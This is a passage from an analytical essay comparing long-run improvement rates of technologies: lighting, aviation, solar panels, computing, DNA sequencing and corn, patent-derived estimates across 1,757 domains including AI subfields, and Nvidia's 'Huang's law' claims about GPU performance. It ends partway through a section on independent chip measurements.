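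Aircraft makers kept improving other things, such as fuel efficiency, after speed stopped being what airlines most wanted. The International Council on Clean Transportation estimates that the fuel burn of new airliners fell about 45% between 1968 and 2014, which means that distance per unit of fuel grew by a factor of 1.013 a year.

### Solar panels

Solar panels cost about $106 per watt of peak output in 1976 and $0.38 in 2019, in 2019 dollars, according to price series from Lafond and colleagues and the International Renewable Energy Agency. A dollar therefore bought about 280 times as much capacity in 2019. This is an annual growth factor of 1.14 (k = 0.13), or a price fall of about 12% a year. Over the same period, cumulative capacity grew from about 0.3 megawatts to about 580 gigawatts, or nearly 21 doublings. The price fell by an average of about 24% with each doubling (the learning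 rate), close to the 23% that Lafond and colleagues fitted to data that end earlier.

Solar panel prices stopped falling in the mid-2000s and held roughly steady for several years, because subsidies, especially in Germany, had raised demand faster than suppliers could purify silicon. Prices fell steeply after new silicon plants opened.

Oversupply makes the newest panel prices hard to interpret. By late 2024 Chinese manufacturers had built far more factories than the market needed and were exporting panels for roughly $0.10 per watt, many of them at a loss. This is a spot price for one country's exports, whereas the earlier figures are averages. Adding it to the earlier figures would raise the growth factor since 1976 from 1.14 to about 1.16, but some of the extra fall in price comes from shareholders absorbing losses and could reverse. The price of solar electricity also includes land, wiring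 and labour.

### What a computation costs

*Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007), the published version of *The Progress of Computing*, has the longest series for computing. Nordhaus measures computing power relative to a person with pencil and paper, who takes seven seconds to add two five-digit numbers and 80 seconds to multiply them. He rates early calculators by how fast they add, mid-century computers by formulas that also include memory and other features, and modern computers by test suites with tasks such as chess and weather modelling. He then divides each machine's computing power by the cost of owning and running it.

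Linking such different tests could introduce errors that grow with every link. To check for this, Nordhaus had a personal computer do 100 billion multiplications and a trillion additions. The computer was 470 billion times as powerful as a person by this direct test, and 410 billion times by his linked index. The two figures are close, but the test covered only arithmetic, so it can't confirm that the index gives the right weight to everything else a computer does.

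After inflation, the cost of a fixed amount of computation fell by a factor of about seven trillion between 1850 and 2006, which is a growth factor of 1.21 a year. Nearly all of the fall came after the trend changed, which Nordhaus dates to about 1944. The table converts his estimates of k into growth factors.

| Period | Computation per dollar, growth factor |
|---|---|
| 1850–1945 | 1.01 |
| 1945–1955 | 1.57 |
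| 1955–1965 | 1.53 |
| 1965–1975 | 1.44 |
| 1975–1985 | 1.24 |
| 1985–1995 | 2.10 |
| 1995–2006 | 1.84 |

Before the break, machines offered only a modest advantage over people. In a 1909 test by Burroughs, a maker of adding machines, a clerk worked six times as fast with a machine as without one. At a contest in Tokyo in 1946, a Japanese abacus champion beat the American army's best operator of an electric calculator in four of five events. Nordhaus warns that estimates of early machines' performance differ by up to a factor of three, but an error of that size would change the growth factor for 1850–1945 by only about 0.01, too little to cast doubt on the break.

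Computing costs were already falling quickly two decades before Moore's 1965 forecast. Nordhaus could not explain the slower growth of the 1960s and 1970s. The rate since 1985 has been faster than a doubling every 18 months, because a computer's performance depends on more than the number of transistors on its chips.

Official statistics show much slower progress here too. The American government's price index for personal computers fell 28.6% a year between 1990 and 2004, about half of Nordhaus's 57.5% for 1990–2002. One reason is that the official method prices a computer's components and features, while Nordhaus prices the tasks the computer performs. Another is that buyers pay for much besides computation. In late 2005 a Dell desktop computer cost $809, including $218 for the processor. The rest paid for the hard drive, software, case and other parts, most of which probably get cheaper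 more slowly. The official index is therefore a better guide to the price of a whole computer than to the price of calculation, which Nordhaus's figure tracks more closely.

Bresnahan and Gordon doubt that users gain even as much as the official index suggests, because more complex software uses up much of the added speed and memory. They argue that the first word processors and spreadsheets mattered more to the average user than later refinements.

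### The slowdown after 2005

Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, extend the series to 2022 for central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose chips in most computers. They match scores on an industry test suite with chip prices. Their decline rates look low because they use base-10 logarithms. A reported fall of 19.5% a year in 2000–2005 means an annual growth factor of 10^0.195, or 1.57, not the roughly 1.2 a reader might assume.

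After conversion, computation per dollar grew by a factor of 1.57 a year in 2000–2005, 1.23 in 2005–2015 and 1.03 in 2015–2022. From 2000 to 2022 it grew roughly a hundredfold, or by a factor of 1.23 a year. These figures do not continue Nordhaus's exactly, because he priced whole computers and the test suite mostly covers servers.

The average for the last period combines very different results. Growth was still 1.10 to 1.13 a year when measured by how many tasks a chip can complete at once, but the cost of computation rose by about 15% a year when measured by how fast a chip finishes a single task involving decimal arithmetic. Coyle and Hampton suggest that demand for scientific computing and AI may have pushed up the prices of suitable chips, and that supply problems during the pandemic added to the slowdown, though it began before the pandemic.

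The main technical cause of the slowdown in computing was the end of Dennard scaling in about 2004. Under Dennard scaling, a smaller transistor used proportionally less power, so engineers could fit more transistors in the same area and run them faster without overheating the chip. When this ended, clock speeds stalled, and manufacturers added more processor cores to each chip, which helps only when software can split a job into parts. Graphics processors suit such jobs, and their performance per dollar kept improving by a factor of 1.21 a year after 2015. How much computing as a whole has slowed therefore depends on how much of it runs on each kind of chip.

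The energy efficiency of computers followed a similar pattern. In 2010 Jonathan Koomey and colleagues reported that the number of computations per kilowatt-hour had doubled about every 1.57 years for half a century, which is growth by a factor of 1.56 a year. In 2016 Koomey and Samuel Naffziger re-examined the data and found that the doubling time had lengthened to about 2.6 years after 2000, or a factor of 1.31 a year. Over a decade, the older rate multiplies efficiency by about 83 and the newer one by about 14.

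Koomey's trend describes efficiency at full load, but most computers are idle much of the time, and designers have found large energy savings in idle computers. The chip maker AMD reported that its laptop processors became 31.7 times as efficient between 2014 and 2020, or a factor of 1.78 a year, on a measure that includes power use at idle. Koomey confirmed the result. Erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, which limits the efficiency of computers that erase information as they work. At the slower rate of improvement, they would take several more decades to reach that limit.

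### Gene sequencing and corn

DNA sequencing has improved faster than all these series outside computing. The US National Human Genome Research Institute tracked what its sequencing centres spent to read a human genome, including labour, chemicals and machines but not most of the later analysis. The cost fell from about $95 million in September 2001 to about $525 in May 2022. Sequencing per dollar therefore grew by a factor of 1.80 a year, doubling about every 14 months. That is faster than all the usual versions of Moore's law except the original, in which the doubling was yearly.

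The cost of sequencing a genome fell fastest after the 2008 switch to machines that read millions of DNA fragments in parallel. From late 2015, when a genome cost about $1,250, to 2022, the cost fell by a factor of only 1.14 a year, much like that of solar panels. By then Illumina dominated the market, which may have weakened the pressure to cut prices.

At the other extreme, American corn yields have grown by 2% a year since 1950, according to Smil. The Department of Agriculture's averages, about 38 bushels an acre in 1950 and 179 in 2024, give nearly the same rate, 2.1%. Yields have risen roughly linearly, by about 1.9 bushels a year, so annual growth has fallen from 5% in 1950 to about 1% now. A field receives a fixed amount of sunlight, which limits its yield, and breeders have to wait for plants to grow before they can test a new variety.

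### Smil's case against Moore's law as a guide

Smil thinks the success of electronics has misled people about how fast everything else improves. In IEEE Spectrum he lists promises he considers unjustified, including hypersonic airliners, individually tailored cancer cures, 3D-printed organs and a rapid move away from fossil fuels. He argues that modern life depends on food, energy, materials and transport, and that these improve by about 1.5 to 3% a year.

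Besides lamps and corn, he cites steam turbines, which became 1.5% a year more efficient at generating electricity during the twentieth century, or 1.8% if the series ends with plants that combine gas and steam turbines. The fuel economy of new American cars rose from 13.5 to 37 miles per gallon between 1973 and 2014, or 2.5% a year. The energy needed to make a tonne of steel fell from about 50 gigajoules in 1950 to less than 20 in 2010, which he puts at 1.7% a year. These rates are an order of magnitude lower than the 46% a year of Moore's law.

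The figures support his warning that the doubling time of transistors is a poor guide to how fast other technologies improve. They give less support to the idea that 1.5 to 3% is the normal pace for everything outside electronics. Nearly all his examples are physical efficiencies, which have limits, and several come from industries that were already mature when his series began. Prices can fall further than efficiencies can rise, as happened with lighting.

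Solar panels fell in price because manufacturers made silicon more cheaply, cut it thinner, raised the share of sunlight the panels convert and built much larger factories. Smil counts solar panels among the products that benefited as electronic components became smaller and denser, but a panel needs a large area to catch sunlight and gains nothing from packing more parts into less space. DNA sequencing depends on computers for its analysis, but its largest gain came from a new way of reading DNA.

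His warning now applies to part of computing. CPU computation per dollar grew 3% a year after 2015, no faster than the efficacy of outdoor lamps had grown over the previous 130 years.

### The series side by side

For prices and costs, the growth factor refers to how much a fixed sum of money, or an hour of work, buys.

| Series | Period | Change | Growth factor | What slowed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
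| Indoor lamps, lumens per watt | 1881–2014 | about 30-fold | 1.026 | Long gaps between new kinds of lamp |
| Work needed for 1,000 lumen-hours | 1800–1992 | 5.4 to 0.00012 hours | 1.057 | No slowdown by 1992 |
| British price of a million lumen-hours | 1300s–2023 | £34,000 to £2.15 | 1.013 | Little progress before about 1800 |
| Airspeed record | 1910–1976 | 110 to 3,530 km/h | 1.054; 1.00 since | Heat, cost, less military demand |
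| Intercontinental travel speed | 1900–1958 | 35 to 885 km/h | 1.057; about 1.00 since | Fuel cost, sonic boom |
| Solar panels, price per watt | 1976–2019 | $106 to $0.38 | 1.14 | Silicon shortage in the mid-2000s |
| Cost of computation, all machines | 1850–2006 | seven-trillion-fold fall | 1.21; about 1.6 from 1945 | Unexplained slowdown in the 1960s and 1970s |
| Cost of computation, CPUs | 2000–2022 | about hundredfold fall | 1.23; 1.03 from 2015 | End of Dennard scaling, supply and demand |
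| Computations per kilowatt-hour | 1950s–2000 | doubling every 1.57 years | 1.56; 1.31 after 2000 | End of Dennard scaling |
| Cost of sequencing a human genome | 2001–2022 | $95 million to $525 | 1.80; 1.14 from late 2015 | Possibly weak competition |
| American corn yield per acre | 1950–2024 | 38 to 179 bushels | 1.021 | Steady gains on a rising base |

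## Large datasets of improvement rates, and where AI falls in them

The table above covers technologies that someone kept good records of, and people tend to keep records of technologies that succeed. Judging whether a growth factor is unusual requires a larger sample, chosen less for impressive results. Researchers have assembled several such samples, and the largest contains estimated improvement rates for nearly every technology in the US patent system.

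### Sixty-two products and six laws

Nagy and colleagues collected every cost series they could find that ran for at least ten years without a gap, used the same unit throughout and included production figures. They used the resulting records, which covered 62 products in chemicals, hardware, energy and a few other fields and were 10 to 39 years long, to compare six laws.

| Law | What cost depends on | How well it forecast |
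|---|---|---|
| Wright | Cumulative production | Best overall |
| Wright with a lag | Cumulative production a year earlier | Much like Wright |
| Moore | Time | Close behind, slightly worse at long range |
| Goddard | Yearly production | Worst at short range |
| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen | Yearly and cumulative production | Worst at long range |
| Nordhaus | Time and cumulative production | Fitted the past well but forecast erratically |

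Nagy and colleagues tested each law by hindcasting. They fitted it to the data up to some past year, then forecast the costs of later years, which they already knew. They scored each forecast by the difference between the logarithms of the predicted and actual costs, so predicting double the true cost counts as the same size of error as predicting half.

Goddard's law attributes falling costs purely to economies of scale. Its short-range forecasts were worse than those of Wright's law, which suggests that accumulated experience matters as well as scale, but they were not much worse, so scale probably explains a good deal. Nagy and colleagues dropped Nordhaus's law from the final comparison for overfitting, although it has the most intuitive appeal because both time and experience ought to matter. When time and production rise together, a formula that includes both can fit the data about equally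 well with many different weightings of the two.

Forecast errors varied about ten times as much between products as between laws. The costs of beer, sodium, cane sugar and aluminium were among the easiest to forecast. Nagy and colleagues used data up to 2009 to forecast that electricity from household solar panels would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a typical error of a factor of two either way. They forecast 2 cents for 2030, with a range from 0.4 to 11 cents, so even a well-documented exponential trend can leave costs 20 years ahead quite uncertain.

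*How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) used 53 technologies to work out how forecast errors grow with time. Lafond and colleagues later found that Wright's law only slightly outperformed Moore's, and that when one forecast was too high the other usually was too. A decisive test between the two laws would need products whose output did not grow exponentially, and the database of Nagy and colleagues doesn't have enough of them. It therefore gives little guidance on how costs respond when demand suddenly surges, as it has for AI chips.

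### Measured rates for 30 technologies

Cost per unit doesn't measure improvements in the unit itself. In *Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance* (2016), Magee, Basnet and colleagues measured the performance of 28 technologies instead. In all 28, the logarithm of performance followed a fairly straight line against time (r² above 0.7, where 1 is a perfect fit). When they plotted performance against the number of patents, as a measure of inventive effort, nine of the 28 fits were very poor.

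In a working paper with the same title, Magee, Basnet and colleagues (2014) concluded that Moore's law describes long-term change better when the data come from many different designs, while experience curves may suit a single design made in one factory. This conflicts with the results of Nagy and colleagues less than it seems to, because the two groups used different kinds of data and Wright's law fit the cost data only slightly better than Moore's law. AI developers replace their designs often, so it is probably more natural to plot AI performance against time than against cumulative production.

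*Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory*, which builds on the same research, reports measured rates of 3 to 65% a year. Triulzi and Magee (2020), in *Functional performance improvement data and patent sets for 30 technology domains*, published the underlying numbers and added permanent magnets and hybrid corn to the original 28 domains. They calculated each rate by plotting the logarithm of performance against time and taking the slope of the best-fitting straight line. This slope, k, is the reported rate, so the top rate of 65% means that performance is multiplied each year by exp(0.651), or 1.92, rather than by 1.65.

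The table shows half of the 30 technologies. The last column is an estimate of k from patents alone.

| Technology and measure | Years of data | Measured k | Growth factor | k estimated from patents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optical fibre, data rate × distance per dollar | 1988–2002 | 0.651 | 1.92 | 0.375 |
| Wireless, data rate | 1970–2009 | 0.504 | 1.66 | 0.425 |
| MRI scanners, resolution per second per dollar | 1980–2006 | 0.475 | 1.61 | 0.343 |
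| Memory chips, transistors per chip | 1959–2007 | 0.432 | 1.54 | 0.454 |
| Processor chips, transistors per chip | 1972–2006 | 0.363 | 1.44 | 0.436 |
| LEDs, lumens per lamp | 1972–2009 | 0.362 | 1.44 | 0.281 |
| Electronic computation, calculations per second | 1943–2007 | 0.330 | 1.39 | 1.020 |
| DNA sequencing, base pairs per dollar | 1970–2004 | 0.293 | 1.34 | 0.124 |
| Aircraft, passengers × speed | 1926–1975 | 0.122 | 1.13 | 0.059 |
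| Solar panels, watts per dollar | 1968–2009 | 0.095 | 1.10 | 0.161 |
| Wind turbines, watts per dollar | 1970–2011 | 0.092 | 1.10 | 0.066 |
| Batteries, watt-hours per kilogram | 1970–2004 | 0.070 | 1.07 | 0.121 |
| Combustion engines, watts per kilogram | 1896–2002 | 0.057 | 1.06 | 0.124 |
| Electric motors, watts per kilogram | 1881–1993 | 0.031 | 1.03 | 0.077 |
| Hybrid corn, bushels per acre | 1996–2015 | 0.012 | 1.01 | 0.048 |

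The median k of all 30 technologies is about 0.15, or growth of about 16% a year. That is well above the 1.5 to 3% a year that Smil gives for the physical basis of modern life, but the sample leans towards electronics and medical imaging, so it doesn't fairly represent technology as a whole. Six of the 30 improved faster than processor chips: optical fibre, wireless, MRI scanners, memory chips, industrial 3D printers and CT scanners.

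Some of these rates are based on few observations. The dataset has 398, an average of 13 per technology, with only five each for 3D printing and fuel cells. Triulzi and Magee fitted only record-breaking values and, where a series was long enough, only those after 1976. Some measures also meet the comparability tests above better than others. For aircraft, passengers multiplied by speed grew by a factor of 1.13 a year, while the airspeed record grew by a factor of only about 1.05. Much of the difference must come from bigger cabins.

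The DNA series ends in 2004, before the machines that made sequencing cheap arrived, and its k is only half the 0.59 given earlier for 2001–2022 costs. Even a carefully measured rate can differ greatly from the rate in the next period.

### How patents become improvement rates

These 30 technologies account for less than 15% of American patents, according to the MIT News article *A comprehensive study of technological change*. In large fields such as software and clinical medicine, hardly anyone has measured performance over long periods. Singh and colleagues instead estimated improvement rates from patents, which exist for almost every field.

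Singh and colleagues began by sorting patents into domains, which are sets of inventions that perform the same function using the same body of knowledge. The American and international patent classification systems divide inventions differently, so a patent that belongs to a suitable pair of classes, one from each system, probably concerns what the two classes have in common. For example, *Quantitative Determination of Technological Improvement from Patent Data* (Benson and Magee, 2015) defines milling machines as the patents in both American class 409 and international class B23C. This method produced 1,757 domains when applied across the patent system.

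The next step is to measure how central each patent is in the citation network. Every patent cites earlier ones and may be cited in turn, which produces long chains, and a patent's centrality is the number of chains that run through it. If five chains lead to it from earlier patents and four lead from it to later ones, 5 × 4 = 20 chains run through it. Unlike a simple citation count, this measure reflects the earlier patents an invention drew on as well as the later ones that drew on it.

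Raw path counts would favour old patents and fields where inventors cite a lot. To correct for this, Triulzi, Alstott and Magee (2020), in *Estimating technology performance improvement rates by mining patent data*, compared the real network with 1,000 random ones. Each random network shuffles the citations but keeps the number running between any two groups of patents of the same class and year. For a patent with c paths,

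z = (c − m)/s

where m and s are the average and standard deviation of its path count in the random networks. They then ranked the z-scores of all patents from the same year on a scale from 0 to 1. A patent at 0.9 is more central, relative to chance, than 90% of its contemporaries.

New patents have had no time to attract citations. One solution is to use the average centrality of the patents they cite, which is available immediately. Singh and colleagues instead used each patent's own centrality three years after filing. The two measures predict improvement about equally well.

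The last step is a regression on the 30 technologies with measured rates, which relates the logarithm of k to the average centrality of a domain's patents. Rezazadegan, Sharifzadeh and Magee (2024), in *Quantifying the progress of artificial intelligence subdomains using the patent citation network*, give the result for the version that uses cited patents. Leaving out a correction factor slightly above 1, it is

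K ≈ exp(6.22·μ − 4.97)

where K is the estimated improvement rate and μ is the average centrality. Since μ is inside an exponential, small differences matter a lot. Raising it by 0.1 multiplies K by 1.86, and K itself then goes into another exponential to give the growth factor.

Triulzi and colleagues report that centrality accounts for 64% of the variation in measured rates. They also repeatedly trained the regression on a random half of the technologies and tested it on the other half, and the relationship held up well across samples and years. Benson and Magee had earlier found a correlation of 0.76 between improvement rates and a simpler measure, the number of citations a domain's patents receive in their first three years. The number of patents in a domain predicted improvement rates poorly.

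*Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* offers a plausible reason why more central technologies should improve faster. In its theory, inventors make progress by carrying ideas over from one device to another, as the Wright brothers did when they compared controlling an aeroplane to riding a bicycle. A central technology draws on many streams of invention, so its inventors have more ideas to borrow. The theory also predicts slower progress in devices whose parts interact strongly, as Koh and Magee had suggested when they compared energy with information technologies.

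### What 1,757 estimates look like

Most technologies improve slowly by these estimates. Singh and colleagues estimate a mean rate of 19.2% a year, with 82.7% of domains below 25%. Only 201 domains, or 11%, improve faster than integrated circuits, whose rate is 36.5%. The 20 fastest are all software, led by the management of client-server networks at 228.8%.

That last figure could mean a factor of 9.9 or 3.3 a year, because of the ambiguity noted earlier. According to MIT News, the published version of the study has a slightly different maximum of 216%, for a domain called "Dynamic information exchange and support systems integrating multiple channels", which would be a factor of 8.7 or 3.2.

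The predicted rates are very likely slopes rather than yearly increases, because Triulzi and Magee measured the 30 training rates as slopes. A regression trained on slopes produces slopes unless someone converts them afterwards, and the figure for integrated circuits suggests that nobody did. The MIT News chart gives 36.5% for integrated circuits, which nearly matches the measured slope of 0.363 for processor chips. That slope is equivalent to a yearly increase of 44%. In the same article, Magee gives the rate for chips as 42%, which is close to the yearly increase under a two-year doubling, so the article seems to mix the two units.

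| Point in the distribution | Rate as published | Growth factor if K is an exponent | Growth factor if K is a yearly increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowest domain | 1.9% | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| Mean | 19.2% | 1.21 | 1.19 |
| 82.7% of domains lie below | 25% | 1.28 | 1.25 |
| Integrated circuits | 36.5% | 1.44 | 1.37 |
| Fastest domain | 228.8% | 9.9 | 3.3 |

### Why the highest estimates deserve less trust

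The patent method does reasonably well in the middle of the range. The estimated k is within a factor of two of the measured k for 21 of the 30 measured technologies. But some estimates are far off. The estimate for DNA sequencing is less than half the measured rate, and the estimate for hybrid corn is four times too high. These comparisons also make the method look more accurate than it is, because the published regression used the same 30 technologies.

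None of the 30 domains is software. The closest is electronic computation, which also has the most central patents. Its average centrality is 0.78, while a K of 2.288 requires just over 0.9 in the formula above. (Singh and colleagues use the three-year version of centrality, in which the highest training value is 0.76.) The estimates for the fastest software therefore extend an exponential curve beyond the range where anyone has checked it. The highest K is also 3.5 times the highest rate measured in the training set.

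Patent-based estimates may be too high for the fastest-improving domains, as electronic computation suggests. Its measured k is 0.33, a growth factor of 1.39 a year, while the estimate from patents is 1.02, a factor of 2.77. Nordhaus's figures for computation per dollar are also below the patent estimate, growing by a factor of 2.10 a year even in their fastest decade. If the estimated k for the fastest software domain were too high by the same proportion, the correct value would be 0.74, and the growth factor would be 2.1 a year rather than 9.9.

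I think a likely explanation is that software patents are central for more than one reason.

Almost every industry now uses computers, so inventions in many fields cite computing patents whether or not computing is improving quickly. Ranking the 1,757 estimates makes the problem worse because they are noisy, and many of those at the top will be too high by chance.

Patents are also an incomplete record of software. Rezazadegan and colleagues point out that American and European law both restrict patents on abstract inventions, that companies release important AI tools as open-source code, and that granting a patent can take longer than a cycle of innovation. Nobody patented backpropagation, the procedure neural networks use to learn from their errors, though the transformer, the design behind today's language models, is patented. The estimates for the fastest-improving software are therefore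 closer to informed guesses than to measurements, though these gaps don't show that it improves slowly.

### AI patents up to 2020

Rezazadegan and colleagues applied the method to AI. They searched American patents granted up to September 2020 for AI-related classes and keywords. Because many patents mention AI as background without using it, they kept a keyword match only if it appeared in the abstract or the claims. This left 19,978 patents, which they divided into techniques and applications. The table converts some of their estimates into growth factors.

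| Field of AI | Type | Estimated k | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural language generation | Application | 1.96 | 7.1 |
| Predictive analytics | Application | 1.38 | 4.0 |
| Dialogue | Application | 1.20 | 3.3 |
| Rule-based machine learning | Technique | 0.92 | 2.5 |
| Multi-task learning | Technique | 0.86 | 2.4 |
| Logic programming | Technique | 0.73 | 2.1 |
| Speech processing | Application | 0.72 | 2.1 |
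| Autonomous vehicles | Application | 0.66 | 1.9 |
| Robotics | Application | 0.59 | 1.8 |
| Computer vision | Application | 0.47 | 1.6 |
| Brain-computer interfaces | Application | 0.10 | 1.1 |

Among the 30 technologies, only optical fibre has a measured rate higher than the estimate for AI as a whole. The estimate must therefore lie between the k of wireless (0.504) and that of optical fibre (0.651), which correspond to growth factors of 1.66 and 1.92. Any rate in this range is faster than Moore's law but well below the rates people in the industry usually quote for AI.

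The study was published in 2024, but its patents predate ChatGPT and the other language models now in wide use, so its rates describe AI before those models. They also give a rare chance to compare the method's estimates with later events. The study estimated that natural language generation was the fastest-improving application, and it has since become the most prominent use of AI. Rezazadegan and colleagues cite the surge of work on text generation as support for their estimate, although they warn elsewhere in the paper that a lot of activity in a field doesn't necessarily mean the technology is improving.

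The estimates for techniques, based on citations between patents up to 2020, have been poor predictors of later progress. Neural networks and deep learning (the use of networks with many layers) were estimated to improve more slowly than the average technique, rule-based learning, and logic programming. Rezazadegan and colleagues defended this result by pointing to deep learning's energy use, the difficulty of explaining its decisions, and an estimate that improving a model's performance n-fold takes about n⁹ times as much computation in practice. These were real obstacles, but the language models that followed are deep neural networks, and developers paid for the computation.

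### Where AI's rates fall

The table below places several AI figures given earlier among the 1,757 domains. The chip rate is Coyle and Hampton's figure for graphics processors since 2015. The algorithm rates are Epoch AI's estimate and Amodei's guess, and the price rates are the two ends of the range in *The Price of Progress*.

| AI measure | Growth factor | k | Position if K is an exponent | Position if K is a yearly increase |
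|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graphics processors, computation per dollar | 1.21 | 0.19 | At the mean | Just above the mean |
| Algorithmic efficiency, Epoch AI | 2.83 | 1.04 | Top 11%, below the fastest | Top 11%, below the fastest |
| Algorithmic efficiency, Amodei | 4 | 1.39 | Top 11%, below the fastest | Above every domain |
| Price of a fixed capability, low end | 5 | 1.61 | Top 11%, below the fastest | Above every domain |
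| Price of a fixed capability, high end | 10 | 2.30 | Level with the fastest | Above every domain |

Under both readings, graphics processors improve at about the average estimated rate for all technologies and more slowly than integrated circuits did under Moore's law. Algorithms clearly improve fast, since even the lower figure for their k is almost three times that of integrated circuits.

The two readings differ most on prices. Under the exponent reading, which has the better evidence behind it, a tenfold yearly fall in price (k = 2.30) roughly ties with the fastest software domain (2.288), and a fivefold fall is well inside the range. Taking the published percentages at face value makes the same tenfold fall look far faster than anything else, at 900% against a maximum of 228.8%, but most of that gap comes from a mistake about units.

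These estimates also don't establish that other software improves as fast as AI, because the only domains near AI's price rates are those whose estimates have never been checked against performance data. Among the 30 technologies with measured rates, the fastest has a growth factor of 1.92, and every AI figure in the table except the one for chips is higher.

The comparison with measured technologies has its own bias, because most of their rates are averages over decades and shorter periods can be much faster. For example, the amount of genome sequencing a dollar buys grew by a factor of about 2.2 a year for the 14 years to late 2015 (k = 0.79). The k for Epoch AI's algorithm rate is about 1.3 times as high, and the k for a tenfold yearly fall in price is 2.9 times as high. Few AI price series are long enough yet to show whether prices can keep falling that fast for 14 years.

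## AI chips and Huang's law

Computation per dollar on graphics processors (GPUs) grew by 21% a year, which looked ordinary beside the patent-based estimates. But Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, has said since 2018 that the company's GPUs improve faster than Moore's law, a claim now known as Huang's law.

### The claim and its versions

Huang announced a "new law" at Nvidia's developer conference in 2018. The Chip Letter's *There’s a new law going on* quotes him as saying that Nvidia's GPUs had made simulations of molecules 25 times faster in five years (a factor of 1.90 a year), while Moore's law would have given a factor of ten (1.58 a year). His figure for Moore's law was generous, since a doubling every two years gives a factor of only 5.7 in five years. But he compared the speed of a program with the number of parts on a chip, and better software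 can also make a program faster.

Another of his examples was AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. Its developers trained it in six days on two GTX 580 graphics cards, whereas Nvidia's DGX-2 server took 18 minutes, about 500 times faster. But the server contains 16 GPUs, so the gain per GPU is about 60-fold. It also cost $399,000, some 400 times the launch price of two GTX 580s. At these prices the gain per dollar is small, although gaming cards and data-centre servers have different buyers and profit margins.

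Tekla Perry of IEEE Spectrum named the law after Huang that spring. Christopher Mims of the Wall Street Journal, whom some accounts credit with the name, brought it to a wider audience in September 2020. The law is usually stated as GPU performance more than doubling every two years. For that, performance has to multiply by only a little over 1.41 each year, far less than in Huang's own example.

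By 2026 Huang was presenting his chips as a replacement for Moore's law. At the CES trade show in January he said Moore's law "has largely slowed", according to Rev's transcript, *NVIDIA at CES 2026* (2026). In his March keynote he said it "has run out of steam", according to Nvidia's own transcript (2026). A slower Moore's law is easier to beat, so it matters whether Huang is comparing his chips with its historical pace or its current one.

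### Dally's thousandfold gain

Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, gave the most detailed account of Huang's law at the Hot Chips conference in 2023. His slides, Nvidia's *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023), run from the K20X of 2012, which could do 3.94 trillion operations a second, to the H100, which could do 4,000 trillion. That is a thousandfold gain in about ten years, or a factor of 2.0 a year.

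Dally attributes the 1,000-fold gain to four causes. WhatPSU's *The Chief Scientist of NVIDIA restates Huangs Law* gives a factor of two for sparsity, which brings the product of the four factors to 1,000 (16 × 12.5 × 2.5 × 2).

| Cause | Gain over ten years | Growth factor per year | k | Can it continue? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number formats, from 32 bits to 8 | 16× | 1.32 | 0.28 | Only for a few more halvings |
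| Complex instructions | 12.5× | 1.29 | 0.25 | Little overhead remains |
| Manufacturing process, from 28 nm to 5 nm | 2.5× | 1.10 | 0.09 | Yes, but slowly |
| Sparsity | 2× | 1.07 | 0.07 | Only if models work with more zeros |
| Together | 1,000× | 2.00 | 0.69 | |

**Number formats.** Computers store numbers as bits, and using fewer bits per number makes it less precise. Neural networks work well even with imprecise numbers. The circuit that multiplies two numbers grows roughly with the square of their length in bits, so an 8-bit multiplier needs about a sixteenth of the space and energy of a 32-bit one. This is probably where Dally's factor of 16 comes from.

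Finished chips gain less, because the wires and memory that move numbers around shrink only in proportion to the bits. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) gives the rule of thumb that halving the precision doubles the speed, so going from 32 bits to 8 would make a chip four times as fast. The H100 fits this rule. Another set of slides by Dally puts its speed at 1,000 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers and 2,000 trillion with 8-bit ones. The total gain of 1,000 times follows from the specifications of the two chips, but the split between number formats and other design changes depends partly on how the gains are counted.

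**Complex instructions.** A processor spends energy fetching and decoding each instruction before it calculates anything. Dally estimated that this overhead is about 20 times the energy of a single 16-bit multiplication and addition. Nvidia therefore added instructions that multiply whole blocks of numbers at once, which cuts the overhead to about a fifth of the energy of the calculation. Removing the rest would save less than 20%, so this source cannot provide another 12.5-fold gain.

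**Manufacturing process.** Dally credits smaller transistors with a factor of only 2.5. In the Nvidia blog post *Heeding Huang's Law*, Merritt (2023) concludes that engineers now depend on invention instead of the physics of smaller chips. But the number of transistors rose 11-fold, from 7.1 billion on the K20X to 80 billion on the H100. Nvidia used many of the extra transistors for the circuits behind the new instructions and formats, so part of the gain listed under those headings also depended on better manufacturing.

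**Sparsity.** Developers can set many of a network's internal numbers to zero without much harm to its results. Nvidia's chips since 2020 can skip two zeros in every group of four numbers, which doubles their peak speed if the developer has prepared the network in that pattern. Dally's figure of 4,000 trillion operations a second for the H100 includes this doubling. Without it, the H100 does 2,000 trillion, and the ten-year gain is about 500-fold, or 1.86-fold a year.

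The list does not include the increase in power use. The K20X drew up to 235 watts and the H100 draws up to 700, so performance per watt rose about 340-fold, a factor of 1.79 a year. The gain in speed is also far smaller at constant precision. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, without the special matrix circuits, the H100 reaches 67 trillion operations a second, which is 17 times the K20X's speed and a growth factor of 1.33 a year.

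### The next factor of five

In June 2026 Dally raised his total to 5,000-fold in 12 years, as reported in the summary of his Singapore lecture in *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* (2026). The gain is still a factor of 2.0 per year, but its causes are partly different. According to the summary, it came from 4-bit numbers and from packaging several dies (pieces of silicon) as one chip, along with complex instructions and sparsity.

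The extra factor of five matches the specifications of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which do 20,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second with sparsity. Going from 8 bits to 4 accounts for a factor of two, and using two large dies where the H100 has one accounts for another. All other improvements together account for only a factor of 1.25.

Adding dies can keep making a "chip" faster, but each one costs money and uses power, so this is growth in size more than improvement in the technology. Number formats can't shrink below a single bit, which is only two halvings from 4 bits. By Epoch AI's rule of thumb, those halvings would raise speed by at most a factor of four. Spread over a decade, that is a factor of 1.15 a year, with no further gains afterwards. Epoch AI thinks there is little or no room left to shrink formats even now. Dally is more optimistic, and WhatPSU reports that he sees further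 gains in simpler number formats, sparser models and better memory and communication.

### Independent measurements

Epoch AI's database of more than 180 AI chips from many manufacturers provides a broader record for checking Nvidia's claims. The table shows the main trends in the database.

| Measure | Period | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|
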